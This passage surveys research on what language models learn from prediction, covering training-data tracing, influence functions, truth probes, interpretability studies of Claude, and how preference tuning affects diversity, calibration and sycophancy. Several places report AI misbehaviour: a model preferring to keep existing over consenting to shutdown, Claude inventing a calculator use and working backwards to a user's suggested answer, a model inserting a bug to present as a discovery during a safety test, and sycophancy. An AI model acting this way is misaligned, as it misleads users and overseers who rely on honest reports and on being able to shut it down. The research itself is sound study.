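This is the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and anybody who wrote out the calculation would write nearly the same line. The match cannot show whether OLMo recalled the result or worked it out. It also does not explain why OLMo chose this calculation, and that choice is a large part of solving such a problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

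Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell behind a rival method on passages of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short pieces that many unrelated programs share.

### Simple rules that match a network's predictions

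Another way to relate outputs to training text is to test whether simple counts from the corpus predict what a network will write next. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built 378 rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, drops others and replaces others with wildcards that match any token, then predicts the token that most often followed that pattern in training. After "Roxy loved to", for example, a rule that ignores the name predicts "play", because that was the most common word after "loved to" in the training stories. The network also predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb".

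For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. That rule's most likely token matched the network's 79% of the time for a model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and 68% of the time for one trained on Wikipedia. TinyStories has 480 million tokens and the Wikipedia corpus has 4.4 billion, both far fewer than OLMo's 4.6 trillion.

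The figures are high partly because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the network's prediction, and with hundreds of rules available, one will often match. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent context that occurs in the training data, matched the network on TinyStories only 56.7% of the time. Most of the difficulty of prediction is in choosing the right rule in advance, and the counts do not explain how the network does that. Nguyen says that the rules describe the network's predictions but do not explain them, and that leading models clearly go beyond such rules. During training, the rules that fit best became more complex, and the fit of the simplest ones eventually got worse.

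### Which documents made an output more likely

None of these methods shows which documents caused an output. A direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the output became less likely. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

Let $\mathcal L(z_i,\theta)$ be the loss on document $z_i$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. Training on $N$ documents minimises their average loss. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

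$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal L(z,\theta).$$

The question is how fast the log-probability $f$ of a chosen output changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero. The answer is

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L(z,\theta^*).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L$ gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the document's loss, so training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction. $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how sharply each parameter change would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ therefore gives the parameter change that would result from training on the document, and multiplying that by $\nabla f$ gives the change in the output's log-probability.

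Suppose a model has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ that it answers a certain question correctly, and 80 of its 100 training documents give the right answer. Training settles on $\theta=0.8$. A document with the right answer has a loss of $-\log\theta$, whose slope is −1.25. The slope of $f=\log\theta$ is 1.25, and the curvature of the average training loss is $0.8/0.8^2+0.2/0.2^2=6.25$. The influence is $1.25\times1.25/6.25=0.25$. One more such document has a weight of 1/100, so the estimated rise in log-probability is 0.0025. Retraining on all 101 documents gives $\theta=81/101$, which also raises the log-probability by 0.0025.

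A large network has billions of parameters, and $H$ has an entry for every pair of them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an approximation that made the calculation feasible for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of their test outputs, an assistant that was asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning".

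For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared little with the reply except words. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about a coalition in Israel's parliament. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew must leave it behind. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages share few words with the reply but have a similar theme. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and cross-language text. They conclude that such role-playing is imitation rather than sophisticated planning, so "plausible text" seems a fair description of this reply.

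Influence was spread over many training passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few of them. But a passage had a sizeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Next-token training would produce this, because a text in which B comes before A trains a model to predict A from B, but not B from A. A system that stored facts independently of their wording could use them in either direction.

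### Answers in some documents, methods in others

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approach to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. They gave 40 questions of each type to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical tasks were simple ones that the models got right at least 80% of the time. For every question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's response and searched the top 500 for the answer.

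| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for factual questions is probably lower because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. A model can only learn an arbitrary fact like that from its training text.

One of the mathematical questions was $(7-4)\times7$, and the 7B model wrote that $7-4=3$ and $3\times7=21$. For questions like this, the most influential documents tended to work through similar arithmetic with other numbers. Such a document can make the response more likely by showing that the brackets come before the multiplication, even if 21 appears nowhere in it. If the model had been recalling the answer, documents containing its two sums should have been among the most influential. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic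 questions, Ruis and colleagues did find steps of the answer in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500.

The pattern was clearest for questions about the slope of a line. For example, the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) is $(47-28)/(74-93)=-1$. One highly influential document for these questions was a JavaScript function that computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)` for any two points. Documents giving the formula in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

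Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. To check whether this correlation arose because the slope questions look alike, Ruis and colleagues used similarly worded questions that required no calculation, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. The correlation mostly disappeared, although the researchers think shared formatting explains part of the original correlation.

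The top 500 are only 0.01% of the documents, so failing to find an answer there would be weak evidence without the contrast with factual questions. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have recalled their answers from rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, especially since documents with the right steps were in the sample and had little influence. They don't claim that models never retrieve memorised solutions.

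These results weaken the argument that an answer based on similar training text can't have been properly worked out. They also fit GPT-4's poor scores in base 9 arithmetic, because the training corpus probably contains few worked examples in that base.

### How far to trust the estimates

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the technique on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating $H^{-1}$ and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also object, more fundamentally, that a change in a network's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

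Ruis and colleagues checked their own version by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from a reading test, then removed 2,000 examples and trained it again. Its accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed the ones scored as most influential. The scores therefore identified examples that mattered, at least in fine-tuning. The same check would be too expensive for the full pretraining of a large model. Their estimates, like those of Grosse and colleagues, leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and cover only part of the pretraining data.

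Another approach is to change the training data and measure the effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data with almost no real-world content before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early stage improved the later training. A model can thus learn something useful about procedure separately from the facts it will apply that knowledge to. This evidence does not depend on influence estimates.

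### Text that no corpus contains

Researchers can't do this kind of tracing for most of the models people use, because the developers don't publish the training data. They can search the public web for matches, but not finding one doesn't show that a passage is new. OLMo's training data is public, so Liu and colleagues could search every stage of it. This mattered in the AIME example, where the matching line was in the post-training data. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues computed influence only for pretraining documents, even though the outputs came from models with further training.

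Publishing the training datasets would not be enough to trace everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. An RLVR dataset can contain the problems and the answer key, but not the attempts that the model writes during training. A habit learned from those attempts may have no close match in any published document. If the developer saved every attempt along with its reward, researchers could trace the habit to the model's own earlier text.

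## Looking inside the network for truth and planning

Tracing an output to its training text doesn't show what the network does with what it learned. The writer Scott Alexander addressed this question in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He was replying to commenters on an article by Kelsey Piper who had insisted that chat models still basically run on next-token prediction. Alexander accepts that prediction shaped the network but denies that this describes what the network computes. He compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, though people doing a sum are not thinking about either. He adds that many neuroscientists believe the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet doing a sum doesn't feel like predicting anything.

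The analogy shows that a network trained to predict text need not contain only statistics about words, but it doesn't show what the network does contain. Training that could produce arithmetic could also produce an enormous collection of shallow word associations, and Alexander writes only that the inside "probably" looks like a model of the world. To show that a network contains more than word associations, researchers have to find something in it that represents a statement's truth, a planned word or an intermediate result. They then have to check that the output depends on this representation and that it doesn't just track how probable the text is.

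### Probes and interventions

At each token, the network holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and updates. The last layer turns them into next-token probabilities. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts some property of the text. To build one for truth, researchers run labelled statements through the network and record the activations at the end of each. They can then average the activations for the true statements, $\mu^+$, and for the false ones, $\mu^-$, and take the difference:

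$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

The probe uses a direction in the space of the network's activations. The further a new statement's activations lie along that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

A probe that works shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with truth in the examples, such as the absence of the word "not". To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations, for instance by adding $\theta$, let the rest of the network run and watch the output. If the network now treats a false statement as true, its later layers must have been using something along that direction. Whether it should be called "truth" depends on the choice of examples.

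### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction in Meta's Llama 2 models. To find out where to look, they prompted the network to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacing activations affected the answer in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. They trained their probes at the end of the statement, because by then the network has processed the whole claim but does not yet have to produce an answer.

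True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth could be detecting probability instead. With negation, a false sentence can be more probable than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model assigns the highest probability to "France", which would make the sentence false.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
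|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on plausibility alone, using non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on some sets in which true sentences were improbable. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger models. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that each statement is true or false, so these networks seem to hold information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

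For the intervention, they measured the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ over true statements, $D^+$, and over false ones, $D^-$. They then added the truth direction to the activations for the false statements and measured again, giving $D^-_*$. The effect is

$$\frac{D^-_*-D^-}{D^+-D^-},$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the network treated false statements just as it treats true ones. If $D^+$ were 0.6 and $D^-$ were −0.6, an effect of 0.85 would mean that the false statements had risen to 0.42. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from sentences about cities and their negations did have an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

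But the direction from the plausibility-only text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They ran these interventions on the Spanish statements without "not", where truth and probability are almost the same. So the interventions show that the network uses the direction, but the evidence that it represents truth instead of plausibility comes mainly from the probes.

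The result also depends on the size of the network. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as they would if the network were representing whether the first number was bigger, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. Every statement was simple and uncontroversial, so the experiment can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Testing that would require popular misconceptions, on which the critics' claim is strongest.

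### Why predicting text could produce it

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, but accurate statements tend to appear alongside other accurate statements. A network that can tell whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the rest better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in a toy one-layer network. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which lowered its next-token loss.

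*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2023) proposes that networks group writers with shared features into personas, and use the personas to tell true statements from false ones. This turns the mixture of sources from the theory of next-token training into a claim about what the activations contain, and it fits the idea that models learn clusters of similar text. On this account, the truth direction marks what a reliable kind of writer would say. It could extend to subjects on which the network has seen no such writer, but it would not expose a mistake that reliable writers share. Learning which texts resemble each other could therefore give a network a useful representation of truth, so learning resemblance and representing truth are less opposed than people tend to assume.

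### The rhyme before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that replaces them with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a small share of text and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features raise or lower others to draw a graph of the steps behind an answer, then tested the graph by intervening on the original network.

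When the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, because it sets up the comparison to a rabbit. When researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Across 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. One line about moonlight became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In the carrot couplet, making the same change at any other token had no effect.

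They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Claude had no plan in the rest or their features failed to capture it. Planning does not seem to require a large model. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in models with as few as one billion parameters, both in rhymes and in question answering.

This shows that a model which writes one token at a time can still consider later tokens, which is consistent with the claim that models produce plausible text. People's couplets rhyme, so a line that leads to a rhyme is the likely one, and an ideal next-token predictor would have to look ahead to write it.

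### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic bears more directly on correctness. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude completes "36+59=" without writing any working:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers, such as a second number near 57. Others respond to exact last digits, here a 6 and a 9.
2. The rough features activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92".
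3. In parallel, the last-digit features activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5".
4. Both results feed the output. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Step 3 is memorised, much as people memorise one-digit sums. It covers only the 100 possible pairs of last digits, not the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the network is not looking up the whole sum. The same feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, it was active where Claude had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the network had used addition to produce a plausible citation.

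A table of last digits learned in base 10 would often be wrong in another base. GPT-4 may not add the way Claude does, but if it relies on such a table, that would explain much of its trouble with base 9.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph doesn't show this procedure, so the explanation was only plausible, although the answer was correct. People explain addition by describing these steps, and Claude presumably learned the explanation from them and learned to calculate separately.

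Working that a model writes before its answer can fail in the same way. In a problem that called for the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the problem called for the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude did compute the square root of 64. A reader could not have distinguished these cases by the style of the working.

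Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Their graphs also leave out what determines which earlier tokens the network draws on. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often it uses them.

### Counting without numbers

Alexander's main example is another Anthropic study, on how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but the network does it by counting. It represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating these curves.

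Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to this task with a method for reading activations as words. They measured how a small change in an activation $h$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

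Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the network's usual output step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens's list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on a set of 50 two-step questions. For $(4+17)\times2+7$, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order at successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Recalling a memorised answer would not require these intermediate steps.

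In the line-break task, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the prompt asked for the length of the line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The network evidently had the count both times, but converted it into a reportable form only when the prompt asked for it.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest of these word directions at every token, over a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the removal affected ordinary text much less. Claude stayed fluent, but where a prediction depended on an inference, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, it wrote something generic that would have fit many similar passages. This sounds a lot like how critics describe language models, but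 the researchers had to damage the network to produce it. The removal did not neatly separate fluency from inference, however, since it also hurt translation and trivia answers while leaving scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test almost unchanged.

The lens mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though the work received some outside scrutiny. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache report that the study was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions.

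### Good predictions without the law of gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them with a force. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits gets as far as Newton. By his law, the force between two bodies is

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Their test gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the network had come to represent orbits in terms of gravity, a few examples of forces should lead it to the right forces elsewhere. It predicted orbits well but did not recover the law.

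In the board game Othello, the network's extrapolations leaned towards the set of legal next moves, a hint that networks learn which moves are legal rather than the full board position. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a network that treats them alike can predict the legal moves just as well, even though it has lost information about the position.

Training a network to predict can favor learning a model of the world, but only as much of one as the predictions need. The network in this experiment predicted orbits accurately but could not correctly answer a different question about the same planets, and its orbit predictions did not reveal this weakness. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores on their test did better when retrained for tasks that depend on the underlying model, so the weakness has practical consequences. Similarly, Claude's last-digit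 table is a procedure that works across many contexts, but finding it does not show that Claude has a general theory of number.

### Wrong answers with the right one inside

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude that explains why a network might invent some facts even if it represents truth and can work things out. In a chat, features for "can't answer" are active by default, but when Claude recognises a name, features for known people suppress them. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the known-person features for Batkin, Claude named a sport seemingly at random.

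Claude also made this mistake without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. The known-person features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name, even though it could not name one of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The title was a plausible guess, but the error came earlier, when the network treated recognising a name as knowing the answer. This account of the circuit is incomplete, since many interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan.

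In other cases, the network seems to hold information about which answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the marks. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

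| Model and task | Best score from token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, common sense | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues then drew 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated highest. This hardly helped on questions that the model usually got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth, but they did not intervene on the network to test this.

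Their probes also transferred badly between tasks. A probe trained on one task rarely did better on another than the token probabilities alone, unless the two tasks needed similar skills, such as answering two sets of factual questions. They conclude that networks encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. A more skeptical reading is that a probe partly learns what mistakes look like on its own task. Marks and Tegmark found better transfer, but with simple statements and mostly in larger models, and the two results are compatible.

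In one case, Gurnee and colleagues used the lens rather than a probe trained on right and wrong answers. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written anything that suggested deception. This is a single episode, which the researchers picked because the reading was striking.

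A network can write a claim that it represents as false without malfunctioning. Marks and Tegmark cite earlier work in which chat models gave more false answers when the prompt described a less educated user. Next-token training alone can produce this kind of gap. An ideal predictor continuing a page by someone who believes the moon landings were faked would need to recognise the false claims in order to write the next one.

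## Before and after preference tuning

The most direct way to see what preference tuning changes is to test the same network before and after it. Kelsey Piper's comparison of GPT-2 with Claude can't isolate that change because the two networks also differ in size, age and data. Checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points in its training, share their architecture, vocabulary and pretraining, so any difference between them comes from the training in between. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint of its OLMo models after each training stage, which lets researchers test each stage separately.

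The training in between still changes several things at once. One version of Olmo 3 examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) was instruction-tuned on about 2.3 million responses written by two other models. A change at that stage could come from patterns in those models' writing rather than from the tuning method. The prompt format also changes. A base model receives plain text, while a tuned model usually receives the prompt in a chat template that marks who is speaking. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Narrative Flattening* that their comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned successor measures the combined effects of training and format.

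Many open models also use direct preference optimisation (DPO) in place of a reward model and reinforcement learning. Turning round the formula for the best tuned model gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant and leaves

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

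Training on this loss makes the preferred response $y_w$ more probable relative to the rejected one $y_l$. DPO has the same aim as RLHF, so the studies below treat both as preference tuning.

### Predicting text that other people wrote

Moving a good predictor away from the corpus has to raise its next-token loss. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and news stories published after the models' release. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the text.

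They were also worse on collections of instructions and chat transcripts, which is more surprising because tuning had prepared them for that kind of text. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on more text from each collection, and the tuned versions still did worse. The tuned models also did worse in a guessing game that depends only on how highly a model ranks the real next token, so overconfidence does not explain the whole gap.

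A tuned model predicts its own text very well. When it continued its own responses, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, it was slightly less certain than the base model.

To see what made the responses so predictable, Li, Shi and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. They sampled more conservatively from the base model so that both models' wording varied by a similar amount overall. They then lined up the responses with software that biologists use to align genetic sequences. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the tuned Llama 2 model wrote the same long phrases in the same order in many responses, with different text between them. The researchers call a phrase an anchor span if it has at least 30 characters and occurs at the same aligned position in at least 20% of responses.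 On average, the most common ten-token run appeared in 60% of the tuned model's responses, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of the responses shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

The researchers suggest that anchor spans serve as an outline, which keeps a long answer coherent but makes the model worse at predicting documents without those phrases. They argue that any model of limited size faces a trade-off between acting and predicting. The repeated phrases fit this account, but the study didn't test whether removing them made the answers less coherent. An outline can organise false claims as well as true ones.

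### Which stage removes the variety

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For responses of $N$ tokens with a total entropy of $H$, it is

$$B=e^{H/N}.$$

A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have $H=N\log 4$ and a branching factor of 4. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions. At the start of a response, it could be 12 in the base version and 1.2 in the tuned version, leaving very little variation in how the tuned version's responses began.

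The training stage that reduced the branching factor most differed between models. On a story-writing task, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another set of checkpoints, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and so did reinforcement learning against a reward model.

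Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that went through the same three training stages with different data. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and used embeddings to measure variety as the average distance between the responses' meanings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
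|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's instruction tuning used written reasoning from only two models, while Instruct's used a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine when a model loses variety. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from Think's instruction-tuned checkpoint and regained some of the variety that Think had lost. Both versions lost more variety in meaning than in wording, expressing much the same content in different words. Preventing Think from writing out its reasoning made it less accurate but did not restore its variety.

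Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, so training a model on a narrower collection of text should narrow the range of text it writes. Much of the lost variety can therefore arise from next-token prediction alone, without a reward for approval.

In fiction, both instruction tuning and DPO reduced variety, while RLVR had almost no further effect. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and compared the continuations with the originals. Among other things, they measured how unevenly each story moves between topics. Human writers tend to dwell on some subjects and leave others abruptly. For the *New Yorker* stories, this unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after instruction tuning, and 22% below after both DPO and RLVR.

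The base model did not match human writers either. Its style varied about six times as much from story to story as theirs, and about 47% of its sentences showed conflict, compared with about 20% in the originals. After the last stage of tuning, style varied about half as much as in the human stories, and only about 7.5% of sentences showed conflict. The human-written endings of the *New Yorker* stories differ clearly in style from those in the study's two other sets, which came from a writing workshop and a public website and resemble each other. The tuned model's endings had almost the same style for all three sets. The researchers did not ask readers whether they found the results duller.

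Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the responses again after discarding the wrong ones. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed errors. Between 57% and 64% remained on mathematics problems, and about 83% on instructions with checkable format requirements. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred both tuned versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the tuned versions' stories were much more alike. The judge saw only one pair of stories at a time, so its preferences didn't measure how similar each model's stories were to one another.

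### Confidence and accuracy

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuning made its calibration worse. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Tuning multiplied the log-probability gap between the model's top two answers by between two and twenty, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy.

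With multiple-choice questions, the probability of a single letter gives the model's confidence. With open questions, the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

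They ran more than 650 such tests, using trivia and mathematics questions, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were overconfident. A version of the base model Mistral 7B with instruction tuning alone stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version with DPO added was significantly miscalibrated.

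The next-token loss explains why calibration can appear without anyone training for it. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Treating each answer as either in the favoured group or outside it, its expected loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3\approx 0.696.$$

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such adjustments if they are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven. To make the adjustment, a network must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer. Consistent with this, base models that first wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated. On school mathematics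 they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the responses.

Instruction tuning uses the next-token loss, so it still pushes the model towards calibration. DPO and reinforcement learning do not penalise overconfidence. But a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, it might give its answers a probability of 30% and be right 30% of the time. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. If most sources repeat a misconception, a good predictor can be confidently wrong before any tuning.

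### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they already believe instead of what is true. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of free-form writing task. To find its source, they analyzed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one, and tuning outputs to score well with a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

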